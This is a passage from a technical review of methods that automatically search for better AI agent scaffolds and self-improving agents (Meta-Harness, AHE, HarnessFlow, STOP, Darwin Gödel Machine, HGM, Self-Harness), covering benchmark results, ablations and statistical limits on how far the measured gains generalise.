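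The next three candidates changed the confirmation step, the wording about cleanup and the time the scaffold waits for a command to finish, and all scored below the starting point. After six failures in a row, the proposer noted that every one had altered the prompt, the completion logic or the handling of terminal output. The seventh candidate left those parts unchanged. Before the first model call, it runs one shell command that lists the working directory, installed programming languages, package managers and available memory, and adds the result to the prompt. The agent no longer has to spend its first two to four turns finding this information.

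This was the best candidate in the search, and it takes only about 80 lines of code. The final scaffold did better than Terminus-KIRA on seven of the 89 tasks. Most of those seven need specialised software, such as a chess engine or a bioinformatics library, that an agent can't assume is installed.

### Checking each edit against a prediction

Meta-Harness leaves it to the proposer to work out whether an earlier edit helped. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this check a fixed part of the search. Its method, AHE, splits the scaffold into seven kinds of file: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs between the model's steps), skills, sub-agents and long-term memory. The seed scaffold has one tool, which runs shell commands, and no middleware, skills or sub-agents.

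In each round, AHE runs the current scaffold at least twice on every task. A second agent, the debugger, reads the traces, writes a report on each task and condenses the reports into one overview. The proposer starts with the overview, opens the reports and original traces as needed, and edits the scaffold's files. For every edit, the proposer must record the failures that prompted it, their suspected cause, the tasks it should fix and the tasks it might break. After the next round, AHE compares these predictions with the results and can undo an edit by restoring the old file.

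With GPT-5.4 as target model, debugger and proposer, ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex CLI scored 71.9%. As in the Meta-Harness experiment, the search and the final evaluation used the same 89 tasks. The gain amounts to 13 more successes in 178 runs (137 instead of 124), and 77.0% was the highest score in the whole search, so part of the gain is probably luck.

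Lin and colleagues then put each kind of change into the seed by itself.

| Scaffold | All 89 tasks (%) | 30 hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| Seed with new memory | 75.3 | 63.3 |
| Seed with new tools | 73.0 | 46.7 |
| Seed with new middleware | 71.9 | 50.0 |
| Seed with new system prompt | 67.4 | 46.7 |
| All changes together | 77.0 | 53.3 |

The memory contains 12 short lessons about edge cases. The new tool is a 1,364-line version of the shell that shows the model relevant hints from nearby files, and the middleware forces one last check before the agent can finish. Added separately, these three changes gain a total of 11.1 points, but the complete scaffold gains only 7.3. Lin and colleagues explain that the memory, the middleware and the prompt all push the agent to check its work again, so together they waste turns on long tasks. The new prompt appeared to do harm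 by itself, but the difference was only four runs in 178, so it is safer to conclude only that it did not help.

The recorded predictions also show that the proposer was better at predicting which tasks its edits would fix than which they would break. Of the tasks it predicted an edit would fix, 33.7% went from failing to passing, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. Of the tasks it predicted might break, only 11.8% did, compared with 5.6% for random guesses, and it missed nearly 90% of the tasks that broke. The search by Lee and colleagues had the same weakness, and six sensible-looking changes in a row each lowered the score.

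Liu's blog post *Agentic Harness Engineering*, which has the same title as the paper, describes two earlier versions that worked less well. The first searched on only the 30 harder tasks. After ten rounds it was still passing between 16 and 20 of them, and the scaffold had filled up with code for particular tasks, such as a fast method for computing Fibonacci numbers. Each task was a thirtieth of the score, so a trick that solved just one looked like a large improvement.

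The second version used all 89 tasks and gave the proposer a ranked list of the kinds of file to prefer. The proposer made 78% of its edits to middleware, the first kind on the list, and the score stalled at 75.3%. Liu's team then removed the list, told the proposer what to read first and ran each task twice, so that the proposer could compare a success and a failure on the same task. This version reached 77.0%. The difference is about three runs in 178, and several things changed at once, so it is weak evidence that the list hurt the score.

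### Choosing which candidate to extend

*HarnessFlow* (November 2026) uses a formula, rather than the proposer, to choose each parent. Every candidate is a complete program and a node in a tree, linked to the candidate it came from. In each of 15 attempts, the proposer, a coding agent (Codex CLI running GPT-5.5), writes a new version of the chosen parent. The agent can still read the code, scores and traces of all the other candidates, and it can copy from a library of 21 modules that do common jobs, such as shortening old observations or checking the arguments of a tool call.

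The formula considers only the five candidates with the highest validation scores. If candidate $i$ has score $q_i$ and $d_i$ direct children, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(i) = 0.65\,\frac{e^{q_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/\tau}} + 0.35\,\frac{1/(1+d_i)}{\sum_j 1/(1+d_j)}.$$

The first term favours high scores and the second favours candidates that the search has rarely extended. The constant $\tau$ is roughly the standard error of the scores, so differences smaller than the noise have little effect. Suppose three candidates score 74%, 72% and 70%, and have three, one and no children respectively, and $\tau$ is 0.02. With the first term alone, the search would choose them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With both terms, it would choose them 48%, 26% and 26% of the time, so it often extends the third candidate even though that candidate has the lowest score. As in AFlow, this is only loosely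 a Monte Carlo tree search, because a candidate's score is never updated with the results of its descendants.

*HarnessFlow* keeps separate test tasks for all six of its benchmarks, which makes its comparison with Meta-Harness more informative than the TerminalBench-2 scores. Both methods used the same seeds, coding agent and number of attempts, with GPT-5.4 mini as the target model.

| Benchmark | Seed | Codex CLI | Meta-Harness | HarnessFlow |
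|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU2-bench (customer service) | 64.0 | 75.9 | 74.6 | 81.8 |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 72.0 | 73.2 | 76.8 | 80.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.8 | 66.2 | 66.3 | 69.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 72.4 | 74.7 | 76.6 | 76.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 67.1 | 68.7 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (short programs) | 28.3 | 30.2 | 30.1 | 32.5 |
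| Average | 58.6 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

Meta-Harness improved on the seed in every row. In the earlier comparison by Jiang and colleagues, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the proposer, it scored below a handcrafted agent on most benchmarks. The contrast suggests that a method that relies so heavily on its proposer needs a strong one, although the seeds and benchmarks also differed.

HarnessFlow leads Meta-Harness by four points on average. The library explains part of this lead. Without it, HarnessFlow's average on TAU2-bench, AppWorld and BigCodeBench-Hard fell from 65.0 to 63.4, still above Meta-Harness's 60.5. The formula seems to matter more. On TAU2-bench, AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified, HarnessFlow averaged 79.3 with both terms, 73.9 with only the first and 73.7 with only the second. Meta-Harness averaged 73.4 on these benchmarks, so HarnessFlow led by at most 0.5 points when it used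 only one term.

That is a large effect for one setting, and a lucky search could have produced some of it. The reported margins of error come from running each finished scaffold five times, so they don't measure how much the result would vary if the search were rerun.

On SWE-bench Verified, the winning scaffold differed from the seed by four edits, which retrieved information from the project's history, handled incompatible Python versions, searched the code by function and class name, and shortened very large patches before submission. The score rose from 67.6% to 79.2% on the validation tasks and from 67.1% to 75.4% on the test tasks. The final test score was 3.8 points lower than the final validation score, which is the direction of difference that selection bias would produce. Across the six benchmarks, the resulting scaffolds cost an average of $0.23 per task to run, compared with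 $0.45 for the seeds and $0.35 for Meta-Harness. These figures exclude the cost of the search.

### Editing the scaffold for each task

Meta-Harness, AHE and HarnessFlow each return a single scaffold to use on every task. Turbo Harness (September 2026) trains a small model to patch a finished scaffold before each run, and reuses the search records those methods leave behind. A completed Meta-Harness search has tried many candidate scaffolds on the same training tasks. For each task where some candidates succeeded and others failed, a strong model compares the code of a success with that of a failure and suggests when the difference helps. It also reviews the tasks where every candidate had the same outcome. A final model call merges the suggestions into a playbook. The playbook for Terminal-Bench 2.1 has six strategies, each with a description of when it applies, and nine edits to avoid.

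The editor reads the playbook, the task and the scaffold's code, then writes a patch. During training it writes several patches for the same task, the target model attempts the task with each patched scaffold, and reinforcement learning makes the more successful kinds of patch more likely. A patch that doesn't apply receives no reward. After training, the editor writes one patch per task, and the original scaffold runs if that patch fails to apply.

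Some patches change only the instructions. For a bug in the Python library Jinja2 that appeared after an update, the editor told the agent to look through the project's recent changes first. Others change the code. For a bug in the web server Gunicorn, the editor changed the scaffold to remind the agent to submit its work after six steps instead of eight, and to recognise one more way of editing a file. The target model had failed that task in all three runs with the general scaffold and succeeded in all three with the patch.

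The best setting of a control can also differ between tasks. On one Terminal-Bench training task, finding the best move in a chess position, the model kept reasoning in prose until an edit forced it to call a tool on every turn. Applying the same edit to every task lowered the overall score by 6.7%.

Zhang and colleagues report gains over the unpatched Meta-Harness scaffold on all seven of their benchmarks. The gain with Claude Haiku 4.5 described earlier came from SWE-smith-MR, their set of 50 test issues from 25 Python projects. On the same issues, Gemini 3.7 Flash improved from 70.7% to 88.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate rose by 2.7 points with Haiku and by 16 with Gemini. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B as the target, the average on four interactive benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 56.1. The general scaffold had trailed Terminus-KIRA on the held-out Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, but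 the patched version scored 55.5%, three points above Terminus-KIRA.

For the small editor model, the playbook and the training raise the score only when used together. On SWE-smith-MR with Haiku, an untrained editor scored 51.3% without the playbook and 50.0% with it, and a trained editor without the playbook scored 49.3%, all close to the general scaffold's 50.7%. A trained editor with the playbook reached 64.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 61.3% as the editor with the playbook and no special training, so a strong model can apply the playbook without being trained to use it.

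Two features of the software tests probably make the gains larger than they would be elsewhere. The SWE-smith-MR training and test issues come from the same 25 projects, so the editor can learn what suits those projects. The agents also had only 40 steps per issue, compared with the 250 that are common on SWE-bench Verified, and unsubmitted work counted as a failure. The training reward for a solved issue is $1 - s/80$ after $s$ steps, which encourages patches that help the agent finish early. With Gemini on SWE-smith-MR, the average number of steps fell from 23.1 to 8.7. Some of the improvement may therefore come from finishing within the 40-step limit, and that part would shrink if the limit were higher.

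## Can the procedure that improves scaffolds improve itself?

In most scaffold searches, the proposer runs on a fixed scaffold designed by people (*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, 2026). The proposer is itself a program around a language model, so a search could improve it too. The gains would build on one another if each better proposer wrote a still better one, but the search might also stall after finding one better proposer.

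### STOP: an improver applied to itself

The seed improver of Zelikman and colleagues is the simplest kind, which asks the model for several new solutions and returns the best. STOP runs each improver on its own code and uses the meta-utility $\hat u$, the average result on a set of ordinary tasks, as the score:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat u, I_{t-1}, L).$$

The first round has four steps.

1. The seed improver receives its own source code as the solution and $\hat u$ as the utility.
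2. It prompts the language model for several new versions of that code.
3. To score each version, $\hat u$ runs it on every task in the set. The version tries to improve the task's starting solution, and $\hat u$ averages the scores of the results.
4. The seed improver returns the version with the highest average, and that version becomes the improver for the second round.

Later rounds may search differently, because the program that does the searching has changed.

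STOP requires a lot of computation because of its nesting. Suppose an improver tries four candidates each time it runs, and the set has five tasks. Scoring one new improver then takes 20 candidate solutions, and a round that tries four new improvers takes 80.

Ideally, the score would measure how good an improver is at improving improvers. That is hard to define because judging an improver means judging the improvers it writes, which means judging the improvers they write, and so on. STOP instead uses success on ordinary tasks. These tasks also involve improving code, so an improver that does well on them is more likely to do well on its own code. Zelikman and colleagues also expect that selecting for large gains in one round will help over several rounds. They acknowledge that neither is guaranteed, and that an improver can get better at the tasks without getting better at improving itself.

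The substitute also depends on having enough tasks. Zelikman and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the meta-utility of every program of up to $l$ characters is within

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{l\ln|\Sigma| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

of its expected utility, where $n$ is the number of independently drawn tasks and $|\Sigma|$ is the number of different characters. For programs of up to 2,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 920,000 tasks. The bound allows for the worst possible program, so a real search may need far fewer, but it offers no practical guarantee.

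### Results with GPT-4 and weaker models

The main experiment, from 2023, used learning parity with noise, the example task described earlier. The set $D$ held five copies of this task, to average out the model's randomness, and the final scores came from new instances of it. With GPT-4, the seed improver scored about 61%, and the average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement. A hand-written greedy loop, which keeps revising its best solution until its budget runs out, scored 64.2%, so simple repetition can improve somewhat on the seed without any self-reference.

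With GPT-3.5, the average score fell from round to round, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. Some of its improvers replaced random strings in a few lines of code. These replacements did little harm to a short task solution but damaged the much longer improver, so success on the task poorly predicted success at self-improvement. Other improvers returned the solution they had received unchanged, which ended all progress. With the open model Mixtral, the average score fell more slowly, partly because most of its changes were harmless, such as better documentation.

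Zelikman and colleagues then took a successful GPT-4 improver from the fourth round and ran it on five new tasks, with no further changes.

| Task | Starting solution (%) | After seed improver (%) | After improved improver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance (a programming-contest problem) | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Quadratic assignment (placing facilities at locations) | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 |
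| 3-SAT (satisfying a logical formula) | 0.0 | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Maxcut (dividing a network in two) | 0.0 | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 |

The improver also helped on tasks other than noisy parity, although it barely helped with quadratic assignment. The table covers one improver chosen for its good results, so a typical run might do less well.

### The strategies GPT-4 wrote

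Most of the strategies that GPT-4 wrote into its improvers adapt standard search algorithms.

- Beam search, the most common, keeps the best few solutions and tries to improve each of them.
- Genetic algorithms combine and mutate solutions. Many versions changed random characters, which almost always breaks a program, but some used the language model to make sensible changes.
- Improvement by parts splits a program into functions and revises them one at a time.
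- Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse solution, and does so less often as the search goes on.
- Temperature control varies the randomness of the model's output, with more variety early in the search.
- Bandit methods divide a limited number of tests among candidates whose scores are noisy.

One improver from the tenth round combined several of these. It kept the three best solutions, alternated between cautious and more random sampling, and shifted towards whichever had produced more improvements. GPT-4's beam searches resemble Tree of Thoughts, which was published after the model's training data ended in September 2021. The model was still drawing on well-known algorithms, but applying them to language model calls was new.

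### A recursive definition of success

Zelikman and colleagues also show how to score skill at self-improvement directly. The definition uses a maximiser $M$, which receives a utility and returns a solution without needing a starting point. Let $\tilde u(M)$ be its average score on ordinary tasks. Now flip a coin that lands heads with probability $\lambda$. On heads, score $M$ on the ordinary tasks. On tails, have $M$ write a new maximiser $M' = M(u^\lambda)$, and repeat the process with that one. Averaged over the coin flips and the model's randomness, the score is

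$$\mathbb{E}[u^\lambda(M)] = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde u(M)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[u^\lambda(M')].$$

The definition refers to itself, but the coin eventually lands heads, so the process ends. If $M'$ in turn writes $M''$, expanding the last term gives

$$\mathbb{E}[u^\lambda(M)] = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde u(M)] + \lambda(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde u(M')] + \lambda(1-\lambda)^2\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde u(M'')] + \cdots$$

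The first term scores $M$ itself, the second scores the maximiser that $M$ writes, and the third scores the maximiser that this second one writes. With $\lambda = 0.5$, their weights are 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The process makes $1/\lambda$ maximiser calls on average, including the final call on an ordinary task, so a smaller $\lambda$ gives more weight to later generations. STOP's experiments used the simpler meta-utility.

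A maximiser that returns itself when used to search for the best maximiser is a fixed point ($M = M(u^\lambda)$), but it need not be a good maximiser. A program that always prints its own source code meets this condition and is useless on ordinary tasks. A program that searches for the lowest score could also be a fixed point, since it may itself be among the worst maximisers. Only the seed pushes the process towards high scores. The GPT-3.5 improvers that returned their input had reached a useless fixed point of this kind in STOP's own recursion.

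### Tuning the prompt optimiser

Promptbreeder (2023) applied self-reference to prompts. It evolves a population in which each member has one or more task prompts and a mutation prompt, which tells the model how to rewrite them. The model sometimes rewrites the mutation prompt as well. Promptbreeder scores only the task prompts, so a mutation prompt survives when the task prompts paired with it do well. This measure is indirect, like STOP's, and can reward a mutation prompt that happened to start with good task prompts.

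In *metaTextGrad* (2025), Xu and colleagues tune existing prompt optimisers for a particular task. They start with TextGrad's optimiser and a version of ADAS, whose general-purpose prompts contain little about the kind of problem to solve. A meta-optimiser reads sample questions and rewrites an optimiser's prompt. It then runs the revised optimiser, scores the resulting program on validation questions, and keeps the revision if the score improves. Another stage tries to combine the tuned optimisers into a single procedure.

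The target model was GPT-4o-mini, and the meta-optimiser ran on the stronger o1. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The task in Word Sorting is to put words in order, and in Dyck Languages it is to close brackets correctly.

| Method | Word Sorting | Dyck Languages | GPQA Diamond (science) | Abstract Algebra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call with step-by-step reasoning | 55 | 5 | 34 | 70 | 41 |
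| Vote of eight | 52 | 12 | 42 | 70 | 44 |
| ADAS version, untuned | 58 | 16 | 37 | 70 | 45 |
| MIPROv2, instructions only | 55 | 16 | 38 | 77 | 47 |
| MIPROv2, with examples | 57 | 26 | 34 | 65 | 46 |
| metaTextGrad | 65 | 37 | 40 | 71 | 53 |

The six-point lead in the average comes from the first two tasks. metaTextGrad scored below the vote on the third task and below the instruction-only MIPROv2 on the fourth, though those test sets have only 68 and 40 questions.

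On Dyck Languages, rewriting the ADAS prompt raised the result from 16% to 37%, and the attempt to combine optimisers found nothing better. The tuned optimiser's advantage almost disappeared when Xu and colleagues changed the target model to Claude 3 Haiku, with which it reached 35%, compared with 34% for the untuned version. The meta-optimiser never changes, although they suggest optimising it in future work.

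### Agents that edit their own code

A coding agent can change its own scaffold without a separate improver, because the scaffold is itself a code repository. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility. Real agents cannot produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with benchmark tests.

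The search starts with one agent that can run shell commands and can view or replace whole files. It then repeats these steps.

1. Choose a parent from the archive. High scores make an agent more likely to be chosen, and a large number of existing children makes it less likely.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It implements the feature in a copy of its own code.
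4. Test the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agents had added tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short pieces of text, and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have missed this route.

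A second search used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. On the 50 search tasks, the starting agent scored 14.0% and the agent selected by the search scored 38.0%. On the full benchmark, they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. This gain was about a third smaller, as expected from selection bias.

The method assumes that agents with higher coding scores are also better at modifying themselves. This assumption is especially weak in the Polyglot experiment, because the agents solved the test tasks with o3-mini but edited themselves with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SICA, another self-editing agent from 2025, relies on the assumption even more heavily because, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, it promotes the best agent so far to write the next version.

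### Judging an agent by its descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues question that assumption. Their method, HGM, judges an agent by the results of its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. If $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$, the estimate of its promise is

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\sum_{a' \in C(a)} \text{successes}(a')}{\sum_{a' \in C(a)} \big(\text{successes}(a') + \text{failures}(a')\big)}.$$

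Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks, and its two children solve 8 and 7. Agent B solves only 10, but its children solve 13 and 14. A scores higher than B, 60% against 50%, but B's clade has 37 successes in 60 tests against 27 for A's, so HGM would usually extend B. HGM chooses by Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each clade from the evidence so far and picks the clade with the highest draw, so a clade with few tests still has a chance of being picked.

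HGM also tests agents on one task at a time and gives more tests to the promising ones. It adds a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. A budget of 800 tests therefore allows about 55 agents. If every agent had to complete 60 tasks, the same budget would cover 13.

To check the assumption, Wang and colleagues measured how well the score that guides each method's search predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, which use the agent's own score, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44. For HGM, which uses the clade score, they were 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, after leaving out the tests most directly related to the result. An agent's own score therefore only weakly predicts how good its best descendant will be. Even the clade score doesn't isolate skill at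 self-editing, since descendants may do well simply because they inherit good code.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) paper proves that an agent with access to the true clade value could reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, and that each self-modification uses one unit of the budget. HGM has only a noisy estimate of the clade value, so the proof does not show that its choices are optimal.

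In a comparison with 800 tests per method, all three started from the same agent.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks (%) | CPU-hours | Polyglot (%) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
| SICA | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

HGM leads the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench by two tasks out of 60, so its time saving is better established than its accuracy advantage. Part of that saving comes from running edits and tests in parallel. In a longer search on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, HGM raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On the SWE-bench Lite tasks that the search had not used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, slightly above the 39.6% that the handmade SWE-agent scored with the same model.

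These searches weren't entirely self-contained, because in the SWE-bench experiments the agents edited their code with GPT-5 but solved the test tasks with the weaker GPT-5 mini.

### When the task isn't coding

An agent that gets better at coding may also get better at changing its own code, but there is no obvious reason why getting better at planning holidays would have the same effect. In *HGM-Dual*, Paul, Quan and colleagues (2026) ran HGM on two planning benchmarks, in which an agent must build a complete travel itinerary or shopping basket that meets many conditions. After 4,000 test runs, HGM had raised the share of fully correct travel plans from 25.0% to 30.4% but had not improved the share of correct shopping baskets.

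The edits were often poorly aimed. In the shopping search, 41.8% of edits repeated a combination of targets that an earlier edit had tried, and 19.4% addressed a type of error that the parent had not made. After 64.2% of edits, the parent's most common type of error was still the most common in the child.

Paul and colleagues therefore used a separate editor that is not itself optimised. Their system, HGM-Dual, gives this editor a summary of each ancestor's revisions and how the results changed. For each parent, the editor writes one general revision and two aimed at the most common errors, and the search keeps the best of the three.

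| Method | Travel, 1,000 runs (%) | Travel, 4,000 runs (%) | Shopping, 1,000 runs (%) | Shopping, 4,000 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGM | 30.4 | 30.4 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| HGM with a separate editor | 47.5 | 56.3 | 56.7 | 60.8 |
| HGM-Dual | 47.1 | 64.4 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

Separating the editor from the planner accounts for much of the improvement, but the separate editor also had instructions suited to planning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separation. The history also helped. In a test on travel planning without the error-specific revisions, adding the summary raised the share of edits that improved on their parent from 31.3% to 41.0%. Half of the 120 evaluation tasks were also in the search set, which probably inflates the scores of every method in the table.

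Here people, not the agent, improved the editing procedure. On shopping, even the better procedure reached its best score early, and another 3,000 runs did not raise it.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) distinguishes agents that repair their own running code from agents that also rewrite the algorithm that improves them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent can rewrite its tools but not the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents also let the self-editing procedure be edited, and have produced gains across several domains. The search can then change that procedure directly, so there is no need to assume that skill at the task and skill at self-editing are the same.

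The extra freedom doesn't guarantee a better result in a short search. In the earlier comparison by Jiang and colleagues, DGM-Hyperagents did better on average than Meta-Harness but worse than ADIAS, whose improvement procedure is fixed. A ten-round search leaves little time for a better procedure to make up for the rounds spent finding it.

The tests can also change during the search. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the search evolves a reviewer agent along with the coding agent. The reviewer assesses work on each Polyglot task before the full evaluation, and the full benchmark still provides an outside check.

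### Self-Harness: no stronger model

Many scaffold searches use a strong model to write scaffolds for a weaker one. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) instead uses a model running in its current scaffold to propose changes to that scaffold. The evaluation system groups failed runs by the final error, the behaviour that led to it, and how directly that behaviour caused it. The model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one recurring failure. It can change only designated parts of the scaffold, such as instructions, checks and limits on tool use.

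The search tests each edit on two sets of tasks but shows the model traces from only one of them. It merges the edits that raise the number of successes on at least one set and lower it on neither. The hidden set is therefore a validation set, although Zhang and colleagues call it held-out. The table gives success rates on both sets combined, before and after the search.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 64 tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | AppWorld, 180 tasks |
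|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 48.6 → 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 → 36.7 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 22.5 → 52.2 |
| GLM-5 | 46.1 → 57.0 | 52.0 → 55.5 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

The edits suited the models' different habits. MiniMax was told to create the required output file early and was given a warning after 50 tool messages. Qwen was told to check for missing software and not to rerun a failed command unchanged. GLM-5's new instructions made environment changes persist from one shell command to the next.

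The largest gains are far too big to be luck, but some of the smaller ones could be. GLM-5's improvement on the hidden SWE-bench tasks was one extra success in 66 runs. An edit that has no effect would also pass the acceptance rule roughly 30% of the time, if the errors on the two sets are independent.

In Self-Harness, even the smallest model, Qwen, improved its scaffold on every benchmark, whereas GPT-3.5 usually made its improver worse in STOP. The models of 2026 are much stronger, but the design of the search also matters. A faulty improver in STOP can damage the process that selects its successor, while Self-Harness accepts or rejects each edit using a test that the model cannot change.

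### Do the gains compound?

Improvement compounds if each round of edits makes the next more effective. A rising benchmark score isn't enough to show this, because a fixed proposer that removed a tenth of the remaining failures each round would still raise a score from 20% to 28% and then to 35.2%. A slowing curve doesn't rule out compounding either, because the remaining tasks may be harder.

For gains to compound, a system must at least be able to change something that affects its later edits.

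| System | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver's entire program | The model, the tasks and the meta-utility |
| Promptbreeder | Task prompts and mutation prompts | The model and the rules of evolution |
| metaTextGrad | The optimisers' prompts and how they are combined | The models and the meta-optimiser |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, including its editing tools | The model, the tests, the archive and the choice of parents |
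| HGM | The agent's code, including its editing tools | The models, the tests and the rules for choosing agents |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and its modification procedure | The model |
| Self-Harness | Designated parts of the scaffold | The model, the grouping of failures and the acceptance rule |

metaTextGrad improves an optimiser but not the procedure that tunes it, so it adds one level of optimisation without a loop. The other systems have some kind of loop, but few of the experiments measure whether the loop makes later edits better.

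The strongest evidence comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with the same archive and parent selection, but had the original agent make every edit. This version's gains soon tapered off, and the self-editing version overtook it on both benchmarks. Better agents therefore appear to have made more useful edits. This could still be a one-off benefit. The original agent could replace only whole files, so gaining a precise editing tool might speed up all later work without leading to further improvements of the same kind. The later agents may also have used more model calls per edit, if they made several attempts at each change to their own code, as they did on test tasks.

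Wang and colleagues' weak correlations are also evidence against strong compounding, since higher-scoring agents did not reliably have better descendants. Together, these results suggest that optimisers can be improved, and in one case that a loop kept helping for longer than a fixed editor did, but they don't show that improvement speeds itself up.

A more direct test would give agents from rounds 1, 20, 40 and 80 the same starting code to edit, with the same model and the same number of calls. If later agents made better edits, and their advantage kept growing, that would be evidence of compounding. STOP's transfer experiment also starts its improvers from the same solutions, but it compares only two and doesn't test either on improving another improver.

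## How far can a measured improvement be trusted?

The scaffold that a search selects can score far higher during the search than on new tasks, even if the search involves no cheating and the scaffold's code mentions no particular task. Probability theory puts an upper limit on this gap, and several experiments from 2026 have measured it.

### A guarantee for every program

The bound of Zelikman and colleagues, stated earlier with an example for short programs, takes two steps to prove. Start with a single improver $I$, fixed before anyone draws the tasks. Its utilities on $n$ independent tasks are independent numbers between 0 and 1. The meta-utility $\hat u(I)$ is their average, and $\bar u(I)$ is the expected value. A Chernoff bound limits the chance that the two are far apart:

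$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat u(I)-\bar u(I)| \ge \epsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2\epsilon^2 n}.$$

But a search chooses among many programs, and any of them might have been lucky. The union bound handles this. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. With $|\Sigma|$ different characters, there are fewer than $|\Sigma|^{l+1}$ programs of up to $l$ characters, so the chance that any of them has a gap of $\epsilon$ or more is at most

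$$|\Sigma|^{l+1}\cdot 2e^{-2\epsilon^2 n}.$$

If we choose $\epsilon$ so that $\epsilon^2 n = l\ln|\Sigma| + \ln(1/\delta)$, the exponential becomes $\delta^2/|\Sigma|^{2l}$ and the whole expression becomes $2\delta^2/|\Sigma|^{l-1}$, which is at most $\delta$ when $l$ and $|\Sigma|$ are both at least 2. (The published proof has the fraction upside down at this step, but the result is correct.) This proves the bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every program of up to $l$ characters has a gap smaller than $\epsilon$.

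A realistic scaffold might have 10,000 characters from an alphabet of 128. For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, the number of tasks is

$$n = \frac{10{,}000\,\ln 128 + \ln 20}{0.05^2} \approx 19 \text{ million}.$$

A tighter version of the same argument would need about half as many tasks. Almost all of the total comes from the length of the program. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% would add only about 4,300 tasks.

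The number is so large because the guarantee covers every possible string, the vast majority of which no language model would write. This coverage also makes the guarantee hold for any search method, because the union bound includes every program the search could return.

### Sixty candidates and one hundred tasks

Suppose instead that someone writes down 60 candidates before drawing the tasks. The union bound then multiplies by 60 instead of by the number of possible programs. With 100 tasks and 95% confidence, the error is

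$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\cdot 60/0.05)}{2\cdot 100}} \approx 0.20.$$

This modest guarantee still allows a scaffold with a true accuracy of 50% to score 70%. The scaffold with the highest score could also be up to 40 points less accurate than the best candidate, since its score may be 20 points too high while the best candidate's is 20 points too low. For a single candidate, the same calculation gives an error of 14 points.

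A real search doesn't meet the condition, because it writes each candidate after seeing how earlier ones scored. In an artificial example, the search set has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the scaffold answers each one from a table filled in at random. The search goes through the questions one at a time, changing the table's answer and keeping the change if the score rises. About half of the changes correct a wrong answer, so after 59 tries the average score is 79.5%, while accuracy on new questions is still 50%. That gap of nearly 30 points is larger than the 20 points the calculation allowed. If the 60 tables had all been random and fixed in advance, the best would have scored about 62%.

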